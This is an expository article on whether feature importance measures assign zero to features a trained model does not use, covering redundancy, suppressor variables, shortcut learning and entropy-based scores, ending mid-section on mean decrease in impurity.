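# Do Feature Importance Measures Give Zero to Features a Trained Model Does Not Use?

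## What it means for a model not to use a feature

A feature importance measure gives a numerical importance score to each input, or feature, of a trained machine learning model. A feature might be a patient's age, one pixel of an image, or one word of a text. Most readers will take a score of zero to mean that the model does not use the feature, and any other score to mean that it does. Whether that interpretation is reliable depends on the measure, and researchers have proposed many. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 methods that all simulate the removal of a feature and record what changes.

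A trained model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns an output f(x), such as a price or a probability of default. Capital letters X1, ..., Xd stand for the features as random variables, distributed as they are in the population, and Y stands for the outcome that the model should predict. An importance score can concern one prediction (local importance) or the model's behaviour over a whole population (global importance). Some of the definitions below involve only f, and others involve only the distribution of the features and the outcome. The difference matters because it is easy to mistake a fact about the data for a fact about the model.

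### Unused features

A feature j is unused if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. That is, f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature j. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, have the same definition under the name "dummy" feature. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, add a measure of how far a model departs from it:

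R(j) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all x and x′ that differ only in feature j.

Here "sup" means the largest difference or, if there is no largest, the smallest number that no difference exceeds. The feature is unused exactly when R(j) is zero.

The condition concerns the function, not the code that computes it. A program that returns x1 + x2 − x2 reads x2 but does not use it. Nor does a decision tree that splits on x2 and then gives identical answers on both branches. Unused features are common in ordinary models. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Of the ten features, only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement kept a coefficient. The other seven are unused, as the formula shows. With a large neural network, nobody can check every pair of inputs,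 which is one reason for wanting importance scores. R(j) serves here only to define whether a feature is used. It would be a poor importance score even if it could be computed, because a linear model with a coefficient of 0.001 on a feature of unlimited range has an infinite R(j).

Two weaker conditions resemble the definition above, which covers all possible inputs, including combinations that never arise. The first requires only that a feature be unused on inputs that occur in the data. These can be a small part of the possible inputs: *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes how the data occupy only a thin surface within the space of inputs when a few hidden causes generate many features. A loan model that responds to years of work experience only if they exceed the applicant's age uses that feature, but it meets the weaker condition because no real applicant has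 more years of experience than years of age. Tight constraints between features can make this condition almost trivial to meet. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) considers f = 1,000,000·x1 + x2, where X1 always equals 1,000,000·X2. No two inputs in the data differ in only one feature, so each feature, taken singly, is unused on the data. On those inputs, f can be written as a function of either x1 alone or x2 alone.

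The other weaker condition concerns a single prediction. It holds if the output never changes as feature j moves through its whole range while the other features keep the values they have for this applicant. For f = x1·x2, changing x2 has no effect for an applicant with x1 = 0, but it does for one with x1 = 1. A feature is unused only if changing it has no effect on the prediction at any possible input. Raskutti and colleagues have two local conditions, that f not depend on the feature in some small neighbourhood of x, or that its partial derivative at x be zero. Both can hold even when a larger change in the feature would alter the prediction. A model that approves every income above 50,000 is flat around an income of 80,000, but a fall to 20,000 would reverse the decision.

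### Irrelevant and redundant features

The definition of not using a feature does not involve the outcome. Irrelevance and redundancy, by contrast, describe how features and the outcome are related in the population, so they do not depend on any trained model.

A feature is irrelevant if it is independent of Y both by itself and given any selection of the other features. A standard example shows why the second condition is needed. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let Y = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they agree. Each flip is independent of Y by itself, because someone who learns only that flip still gives Y even odds, but someone who learns both knows Y for certain. A redundant feature does carry information about Y, but is independent of Y given all the other features.

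These definitions follow *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994), which motivates them with a harder version of the same example. It has five binary features, with Y = X1 XOR X2, X4 always the opposite of X2, and X5 always the opposite of X3. The paper applies four definitions of relevance from the literature to this example. Plain dependence on Y makes none of the features relevant, another definition makes all of them relevant, and the remaining two make only X1 relevant, which puts X2 and X4 in the same class as X3 and X5. But X3 and X5 are always useless, whereas a predictor needs either X2 or X4. The paper therefore distinguishes two degrees of relevance. X1 is strongly relevant, meaning that removing it always reduces a predictor's accuracy. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, which is what "redundant" means here.

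*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out that a redundant feature need not be a copy of another feature. If Y = X1 and X2 is a noisy measurement of X1, then X2 is redundant and X1 is not. Encoding can also create redundancy. For a neural network, people often encode a four-valued feature such as colour as four 0/1 indicators, exactly one of which equals 1. Any three indicators determine the fourth, so each one is redundant, even if colour is the only feature that matters.

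A feature is redundant if it can be dropped while all the others are kept. As the indicators show, several features can each be redundant even though they cannot all be dropped together. A Markov boundary is a minimal set of features that leaves nothing further to learn about Y from the others. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), every Markov boundary contains all the strongly relevant features, no irrelevant ones, and possibly some weakly relevant ones. If X1 and X2 are always equal and Y = X1, then X1 alone and X2 alone are both Markov boundaries. Neither feature is strongly relevant, but dropping both removes all the information about Y.

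### Two models that agree on all the data

That last case is worth keeping, since it is the simplest one in which the data and the model give different answers. Let X1 and X2 always be equal, and let Y = X1. The distribution of X1 hardly matters; where numbers help, take it to be a fair coin flip. Now compare two models:

- Model A is f = x1.
- Model B is f = (x1 + x2)/2.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use model A with coin flips. Raskutti and colleagues discuss both models with normally distributed features, except that they swap the two features in A. On the inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), both models return 0 and 1 and make no errors. They differ only on inputs that never occur. At (1, 0), model A returns 1 and model B returns 1/2; at (0, 1), model A returns 0 and model B returns 1/2. R(2), the largest change that x2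 can cause, is therefore 0 for A and 1/2 for B, so model B uses X2 and model A does not.

These two models are among infinitely many that fit the data perfectly. Any model of the form (1 − w)·x1 + w·x2 does so, including 3·x1 − 2·x2, and its reliance on X2 is the size of w. All of them would fit further data from the same population equally well, although the training method tends to favour some over others.

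Whether a model uses a feature is thus a separate question from whether the feature is irrelevant or redundant, and all six combinations exist. In the table, X3 is an extra coin flip unrelated to everything else.

| | Adds information that the others lack | Redundant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | X2 in f = x1 XOR x2, where Y = X1 XOR X2 | X2 in model B | X3 in f = x1 + 0.1·x3, where Y = X1 |
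| Unused | X2 in f = 1/2, where Y = X1 XOR X2 | X2 in model A | X3 in model A |

Linear regression on the XOR data produces the constant model in the lower left cell. Neither feature correlates with Y, so both coefficients are zero and the model uses neither feature, even though the two together determine Y.

The field's terms don't clearly distinguish these rows and columns, so X2 in model A can correctly be called both irrelevant and weakly relevant. Janzing and colleagues call it "irrelevant", meaning that the function does not depend on it. In the feature selection tradition of John and colleagues, it is weakly relevant because it predicts Y perfectly when X1 is missing.

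### The dummy property and its converse

People expect zero scores to meet two requirements. The dummy property requires every unused feature to get importance zero, so if a measure has this property, a nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi list it among their axioms and consider it natural, and Janzing and colleagues state it under the name "Sensitivity". The converse of the dummy property requires every feature with importance zero to be unused, so a zero from a measure that satisfies it proves that the model does not use the feature.

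Either property is easy to satisfy alone. A measure has the dummy property if it gives every feature zero, and it satisfies the converse if it gives every feature 1. Among serious measures, the converse is usually harder to satisfy, because most scores are averages, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. Partial dependence, for example, fixes feature j at some value, averages the model's output over the other features as they vary in the population, and traces how this average changes with the fixed value. The curve is flat for an unused feature, but it can also be flat for a feature the model uses. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, f = x1·x2, X1 and X2 are independent, and X2 averages zero. The curve for x1 is then flat at zero because the positive and negative effects of x1 cancel. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) goes further for local scores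 and constructs models that receive the same score even though they differ, around an input, in exactly the behavior being tested.

A measure can have both the dummy property and its converse only if it evaluates the model on some inputs that do not occur in the data, such as (1, 0), where nobody has had reason to check what the model does. Models A and B return the same outputs on every input that does occur, so a measure that uses only those inputs must give X2 the same score in both models. If that score is zero, the converse fails for B, and if it is not, the dummy property fails for A.

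The dummy property does not suit every purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) accept it for explaining a particular model, for instance to an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down. They reject it for biological discovery, where a gene the model does not use may be as informative as the correlated gene it does use. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) makes a similar point about fairness, noting that race or gender can affect a model's predictions through associated inputs even when neither is itself an input. These are good reasons to want a score that measures something other than use, but such a score is not evidence that the model uses a feature. Anyone who wants to know what a trained model relies on needs a measure with the dummy property.

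*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) replaces both requirements with one about the data. Under its "minimal axiom", a measure must give a feature zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. The paper treats a trained model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data, so the model's peculiarities count as estimation error. It also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes the case of X1 = X2. But the conflict remains if X2 is X1 plus a little noise and Y = X1 as before. The minimal axiom then requires a zero for X2, while the converse of the dummy property forbids a zero if the model is B.

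### Which irrelevance a zero stands for

Raskutti and colleagues treat this kind of conflict as a disagreement about what counts as relevant. They borrow from hypothesis testing the practice of stating what the absence of an effect would mean before looking for the effect. For each sense of relevance they define a "null importance", the condition under which a feature counts as irrelevant in that sense. The functional null is R(j) = 0, which holds for exactly the unused features. The marginal null is independence of the feature and Y. The conditional null is independence of the two given all the other features, which covers both irrelevant and redundant features. A feature satisfies the risk-based null if the best models of some chosen class predict equally well without it, and the causal null if intervening on it would not change the distribution of Y.

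A feature can satisfy one of these conditions and violate another. Suppose that X determines M and M determines Y. Given M, X provides no further information about Y, but intervening on X changes Y, so X satisfies the conditional null and violates the causal one. Or let X2 = X1² and Y = X1². X2 is redundant because it is a function of X1, but a linear model can predict Y perfectly only if it has X2. For any importance measure, we can ask which null it targets and whether a zero score implies that null. Correlation with the outcome targets the marginal null, but zero correlation does not imply it. For example, if X is standard normal and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y.

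For a trained model, the functional and conditional nulls are the most important pair to compare, because many measures use the data while many readers want to know about the model. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two nulls coincide under conditions on the outcome, the features, the range of the data and the smoothness of f.

The equivalence requires the outcome to be deterministic, with Y = f(X) exactly, so a trained model must never err. It fails for the constant model on the XOR data, which uses neither feature even though each is informative given the other. If f is instead the true average of Y given the features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the equivalence also holds with noise, provided the noise is additive and independent of the features. It can fail when the size of the noise depends on the features. For example, if Y is normally distributed with mean X1 and variance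 X2, the average of Y does not depend on X2, but X2 is still informative about how far Y will be from that average.

Feature j must also not be redundant, meaning that it can still vary once the other features are fixed. In the running example, neither feature can vary once the other is fixed. Both features therefore satisfy the conditional null in model B, although the model uses both. In model A, even X1 satisfies it, although X1 is the only feature that affects the output.

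The last condition, rich support, requires feature j to have a probability density, given the other features, that is positive almost everywhere on its range. The proof uses the partial derivative of f, and for that step the range should also have no gaps. If a feature always lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, a model can be constant on each interval and jump in the gap. The derivative is then zero at every input in the data, even though the feature determines the output.

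Even under these assumptions, the result links the conditional null only to the weaker condition described earlier, that the model does not use the feature on inputs that occur. Concluding that the model does not use the feature anywhere requires a continuous f and data with positive density across the whole input space. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99 meet the density requirement in theory, but a sample of any practical size will contain no cases where one is very high and the other very low.

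## Why training makes models use irrelevant and redundant features

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a finite set of examples, and little in this procedure stops the model from using features it does not need. The Lasso left most of the diabetes features unused, but many training methods give every feature some influence on the output. A feature can gain influence because it duplicates a useful feature, helps cancel noise in another feature, or happens to correlate with the outcome in the training data.

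### Chance

Let Y = X1 + E, where the noise E has standard deviation σ, and let X2 be an irrelevant feature, independent of both X1 and E. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares regression chooses the weights w1 and w2 that minimise the sum of squared errors over n training examples. In a sample where X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, the weight on X2 is

w2 ≈ (1/n) · Σ x2·e,

where the sum runs over the examples. Each product x2·e averages zero and has standard deviation σ, so the mean of n such products has standard deviation σ/√n. With n = 100 and σ = 1 that is 0.1, compared with a weight of about 1 for X1. More data shrink the weight, to around 0.01 with 10,000 examples, but with continuous noise the probability that it is exactly zero is itself zero. Ordinary regression therefore ends up using practically every irrelevant feature in the data.

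Unlike least squares, the Lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If the features are uncorrelated, the penalty moves each least squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight smaller than that amount to exactly zero. Suppose the amount is 0.2, which is two standard deviations in this example. About 95% of irrelevant features then get a weight of zero, so the model uses about one in 20 of them. The weight on X1 also falls, from about 1 to about 0.8.

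### Copies

When X1 and X2 are always equal and Y = X1, any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly, so the weights a model ends up with depend on the training method. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 for model A, with weights (1, 0), and 1/2 for model B, with weights (1/2, 1/2). No other split has a smaller sum of squares than model B, so a very small ridge penalty leads to model B. With ten copies, each would get a weight of 1/10. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, also arrives at model B if both weights start at zero, because they then receive identical updates. The Lasso penalty is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and every split in between, and a program may well put all the weight on one copy, chosen by something as arbitrary as the order of the columns.

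The copy need not be exact. Let X1 have variance 1, let X2 be X1 plus independent noise of variance 0.1, and let Y = X1 as before. Least squares without a penalty gives the weights (1, 0), since X2 is redundant and noisier. But if we add 0.1·(w1² + w2²) to the mean squared error, the best weights solve

1.1·w1 + w2 = 1 and w1 + 1.2·w2 = 1,

which gives w1 = 0.625 and w2 = 0.3125. The redundant feature gets half as much weight as the one that determines the outcome, because spreading the weight saves more in penalty than it costs in accuracy.

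A feature's units also affect how much a model relies on it. Suppose Y = X1 and X2 = 10·X1, for example because X1 is a length in centimetres and X2 is the same length in millimetres. The weights with the smallest sum of squares that reproduce Y are 1/101 on X1 and 10/101 on X2. X2 then supplies 100/101 of the output, or about 99%, although it contains the same information as X1.

### Suppressor variables

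A feature can improve a model even if it is independent of the outcome. Let X1 = Y + D and X2 = D, where the disturbance D is independent of Y. X1 is a contaminated measurement of the outcome, and X2 is the contamination alone. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which equals Y exactly. If Y and D both have mean 0 and variance 1, the best model without X2 is x1/2, which has a mean squared error of 1/2. Statisticians call a feature like X2 a suppressor variable. It is not irrelevant in the sense defined earlier, because it adds information about Y when X1 is known, but an analyst who checks each feature's correlation with the outcome will conclude that it is irrelevant.

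*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A doctor measures blood glucose G to find out whether a patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has already eaten breakfast. The reading is G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and is independent of diabetes. Suppose the reading is 130. If C = 110, the formula predicts about 129 without diabetes and 169 with it, so the patient almost certainly does not have diabetes. If C = 10, it predicts 89 and 129, so the patient almost certainly does. A good model must therefore use C, and for a given reading, a higher C must lower the predicted probability of diabetes. Someone who interpreted the model causally would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe attribute this negative relationship to collider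 bias, in which independent causes (here C and Y) become dependent once we fix their common effect (G).

Pixels can be suppressors as well. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanation methods, uses synthetic images in which only a small block pattern distinguishes the two classes. Smoothing the noise in these images makes neighbouring pixels share some of it. A pixel outside the pattern then indicates how much noise is in a nearby pixel inside it, and a classifier can subtract that noise.

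Martin and Haufe report that the weights of linear models highlight suppressors (Haufe et al., 2014) and that many popular importance measures are also susceptible to them (Wilming et al., 2023). Some researchers in this tradition want a measure to give zero to any feature that is independent of the outcome. That requirement may suit scientific discovery, but it would give a false zero to x2 in the model x1 − x2, which relies on x2 exactly as much as on x1. It would also give zero to both coin flips in the XOR model, even though they are the only features that model uses.

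### Spurious correlations

A suppressor improves predictions wherever the noise behaves as it did in training, but a spurious feature predicts the outcome only through an association that may not hold elsewhere. The association often comes from confounding, in which a third factor affects both the feature and the outcome. Suppose that two hospitals supply scans to a dataset and each prints its own mark on the images. If 40% of patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second have the disease, a model can use the mark to predict disease, though the mark has nothing to do with the illness. A model that relies on the mark will overestimate the probability of disease at a third hospital that uses the first hospital's mark but has few cases.

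Selective data collection can create an association without any such factor. Suppose Y and Z are independent fair coin flips, and the dataset contains only cases where at least one of them is 1. Y is then always 1 when Z = 0, but only half the time when Z = 1. Z predicts Y only because the dataset leaves out the cases where both are 0.

Much of the research uses images. In Waterbirds, a common test dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is often to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. A "feature" in such studies is a pattern spread over many input variables, such as a background of thousands of pixels.

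If the reliable features leave some doubt about the outcome, training can reduce the error by using a spurious one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as having to carry information about the outcome during training that the reliable feature lacks. This definition excludes the more puzzling cases, where the spurious feature is redundant. For example, networks use the background to classify waterbirds, even though the bird's body determines the class and a model could fit the training data perfectly without the background.

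### When a reliable feature would suffice

A small example shows this behaviour. Let y be 1 or −1, and let every training input be (y, 3y). The feature x1 is reliable, while x2 is spurious and takes larger values. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of its score, w1·x1 + w2·x2. The margin of an example is y times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest w1² + w2² among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

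Here every margin equals w1 + 3·w2, and the smallest weights that bring it to 1 are (0.1, 0.3). The second weight is larger because, as with the copy in millimetres, the same weight changes the score more when the feature has larger values. For y = 1, x1 contributes 0.1 to the score and x2 contributes 0.9. If the association between x2 and y later reverses, so that the input is (1, −3), the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the prediction is wrong, even though x1 still has the correct sign.

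Exceptions in the training data can prevent this. If the data also include (1, −3) and (−1, 3), then w1 − 3·w2 must be at least 1 too, and the smallest weights become (1, 0). *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from this observation. Real datasets contain exceptions, such as cows on sand instead of grass, but classifiers still use the background, and the paper gives two reasons why.

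One reason, which they call geometric skew, is that the exceptions are few, and a few examples are easier to separate than many, presumably because a small group contains fewer hard cases. If the exceptions above are replaced by (7, −3) and (−7, 3), in which the reliable feature is unusually clear, the maximum-margin weights become (0.25, 0.25). On the majority, x2 still supplies 0.75 of a score of 1, and an ordinary case with the association reversed, (1, −3), gets −0.5. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for a class of easy tasks. In their result, r is the size of the weights that a classifier using only the reliable features needs for the exceptions, divided by the size it needs for all the data. If the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the full classifier is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. With r = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8, and as r approaches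 1 the upper limit falls to zero.

The other reason, statistical skew, depends on how long training lasts. If the spurious feature agrees with the outcome with probability p, the first step of gradient descent changes its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. At p = 0.9, the change is 0.8 times that for a perfectly predictive feature of the same size. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the training error falls, and the spurious feature's contribution relative to the reliable one shrinks only roughly as 1/ln t after t steps. Halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset in which the spurious feature matched the outcome in half the examples, then duplicated those examples until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry of the data, but neural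 networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature, both with handwritten digits and with photographs of objects.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute models' use of unneeded features to the training objective. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, keeps falling as margins grow, even after every prediction is right. On data that a linear model can separate, this pushes gradient descent towards the maximum-margin classifier. In their main experiment, the data had 300 features: one equal to the outcome, one spurious feature that agreed with it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On test data where the spurious feature agreed only 10% of the time,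 its accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had used the spurious feature to classify most of the training examples and the noise features to fit the exceptions, which hid the spurious feature's errors during training.

If unequal margins are the problem, a loss that penalises large margins should help. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses and measured accuracy on the group each model handled worst, for example waterbirds on land. This accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These gains are useful but far from a full solution. Puli and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier with equal margins relies only on the reliable feature, but the proof assumes that this feature equals the outcome exactly. The weights (0.25, 0.25) above give every training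 example a margin of 1, yet that classifier still relies mostly on x2 for ordinary cases.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They prove that, for linear networks, a strong penalty on large margins leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error. Squared error also favours the features of the largest clusters of examples, provided the examples vary within each cluster. The push towards large margins is therefore not the only cause of reliance on spurious features.

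### Simplicity and availability

Simplicity, as well as large values, can make a feature easy to use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one threshold. A "five-slab" feature alternates between the classes over five intervals, so it needs four. When the data contained one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each fully predictive by itself, the networks used only the linear one. Shuffling the other 49 across examples had no effect on the predicted classes, whereas shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance.

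Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck, and four standard networks all used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In another experiment, the data contained a linear feature that was only 95% predictive and seven-slab features that were 100% predictive. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, but networks trained with it stopped at about 95%. Training can evidently produce a model that relies on a less predictive feature and leaves a fully predictive one unused.

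Puli and colleagues object that a preference for simplicity cannot explain a choice between two linear features, as in their own experiment, and that it describes only the early part of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) explain why small networks do not learn the better feature later in a version of the XOR task. They add a linear feature that matches the outcome in all but a few cases. Gradient descent learns this feature first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, little error remains to drive further learning, so the XOR rule stays suppressed.

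LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the exceptions become rare enough as the number of features grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. When the exceptions remain a constant share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but still uses the spurious feature, which it keeps in a separate group of units.

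In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat size and simplicity as two sources of availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature. They compare availability with predictivity, the share of cases in which the feature indicates the right class. Even an optimal classifier may give some weight to a spurious feature, so they measured how much more a model relied on it than an optimal classifier would. With a reliable feature that was 90% predictive and a spurious one that was 85% predictive but 64 times as large, their networks relied too much on the spurious feature, and deeper networks did so more. An image classifier also relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy for birds in front of the wrong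 background. Lim and colleagues later measured availability directly on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that it was higher for the shortcuts a network had learned than for the true labels.

Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models. Their result seems to conflict with the (y, 3y) example, probably because the data differ. Their classes overlap, so one balance between the two features minimises the error, and a linear model can undo a difference in size by adjusting its weights. If the classes do not overlap, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the features' sizes can determine which set the model learns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a rule for a case of that kind, in which a linear model learns from one reliable and one spurious feature. The spurious feature dominates if its size times (2α − 1) exceeds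 the size of the reliable feature, where α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the outcome. With sizes of 3 and 1, as in (y, 3y), it dominates whenever α is above two thirds.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) shows that these preferences also depend on the amount of training data. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. A more complex model makes this total shorter only when there are enough examples. If the reliable feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.1 bits per example, the network should switch to the reliable feature at 10,000 examples. In tests on images of digits with spurious colours and watermarks, the predicted and observed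 switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because beyond a certain amount the networks switched from the shape of the digit to the watermarks, which were unreliable and hard to memorise but more predictive in training.

The training algorithm and its settings also affect which features a model uses, so two teams can train the same network on the same data and get models that rely on different features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. On digit images with a spurious pixel, ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) recommends larger steps. This agrees with Puli and colleagues' finding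 that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points with the step size and the penalty on large weights.

### Language models

In text, a spurious feature can be as abstract as a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on simple facts, such as which country a place belongs to, and gave each subject area its own grammatical pattern. With the familiar wording, the versions tuned to follow instructions completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly. When the researchers phrased the same facts in another area's pattern, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their antonyms, accuracy remained at 90% to 93%. The drop from switching patterns was similar in small and large models, at 51 points for the model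 with 1 billion parameters and 54 points for the one with 13 billion.

Shaib and colleagues built the link between grammar and subject into the data, so we cannot tell from this experiment how often such links arise naturally. Their tests of existing models gave mixed results. In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, with synonyms in place of key words. Switching to the grammatical pattern of another subject lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from 61% to 46%, but lowered Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

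*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which associations between certain surnames and personal attributes were planted in the training data. The resulting models gave false answers with high confidence. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of the data, that kernel methods, a class of learning methods, must rely on such correlations to generalise well. A variant that memorises its training data avoids the problem but generalises poorly. This makes it hard to dismiss reliance on spurious features as a simple defect of training, since any model that makes predictions about new cases has to extend some correlation beyond its training examples.

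### What a faithful score has to include

To describe the trained model correctly, an importance measure must give all these features nonzero importance. For the classifier with weights (0.1, 0.3), it should rank x2 far above x1 even though x2 will cause the errors, because x2 supplies nine tenths of the classifier's score on the training data. High importance is therefore no evidence that a feature is a sound basis for prediction. Judging that requires knowing how the feature's association with the outcome arose and whether it will still hold where the model is used.

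## Entropy-based measures: mutual information and impurity reduction in trees

Entropy measures uncertainty, and many importance scores measure how much a feature reduces it. The entropy may be that of the outcome, the model's output, or the outcome among the training examples that reach a given node of a decision tree. Whether a score is evidence about the model depends on which of these entropies it uses.

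### Entropy and mutual information

If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log2 p(y).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after we learn X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Information gain is mutual information calculated from training examples, where X is the answer to a question that splits the examples, such as whether a patient is over 50.

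The two hospitals that print their own marks on scans have disease rates of 40% and 10%. If they supply equal numbers of patients, 25% of all patients have the disease, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Within the hospitals, the entropies are 0.971 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.720. The mark therefore carries 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits of information about the disease.

### Information about the outcome and about the output

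The mutual information between a feature and the outcome, I(Xj; Y), does not involve a model, so it is the same for every model trained on the data. Raskutti and colleagues point out that, unlike correlation, mutual information identifies the marginal null exactly. Conditional mutual information, given all the other features, identifies the conditional null in the same way, but it does not involve a model either.

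We can make the scores depend on the model by replacing Y with the model's output f(X). The table shows the resulting scores in bits when the features are fair coin flips. The last column is for the constant model that linear regression produces on the XOR data.

| Mutual information between | X2 in model A (unused) | X2 in model B (used) | X1 in f = x1 XOR x2 (used) | X1 in f = 1/2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
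| Feature and outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature and outcome, given the other feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature and output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature and output, given the other feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Model A does not use X2, but the mutual information between X2 and the output is one bit, because X2 always equals X1 and therefore the output. Raskutti and colleagues note that when the feature is a protected attribute such as gender, zero mutual information is the fairness criterion called demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute. A model can meet that criterion and still use the attribute, as the XOR column shows.

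Only the score in the last row is zero for both unused features. If a model does not use feature j, the other features determine its output, so feature j adds no information about that output. This score therefore has the dummy property. The converse fails for model B, which uses a feature that scores zero. The same must happen for model B under any measure that has the dummy property and evaluates a model only on inputs that occur.

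Even this score is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a feature, because entropy does not depend on how much the output changes. In f = x1 + 0.1·x3, where x1 and x3 are independent coin flips, both features score 1 bit, although x1 changes the output ten times as much. The score is also hard to estimate. With 30 binary features, the 29 other than the one being scored have over 500 million possible combinations. If no combination appears twice in the data, an estimate from the observed frequencies is zero for every feature.

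### Mean decrease in impurity

A decision tree is a series of tests, each on a single feature. Each test splits the training examples at a node into groups, and each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees or takes a majority vote among them. The algorithm trains each tree on a random sample of the examples and considers only a random subset of the features when it picks the best split at each node.

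Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) is among the most widely used importance scores for forests, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*. The impurity i(t) of a node t describes how mixed the outcomes of its N(t) training examples are. It can be their entropy, their variance, or the Gini index, which for two classes with shares p and 1 − p is 2p(1 − p). If a split sends N(L) examples to the left and N(R) to the right, it decreases the impurity by

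Δ(t) = i(t) − (N(L)/N(t)) · i(L) − (N(R)/N(t)) · i(R).

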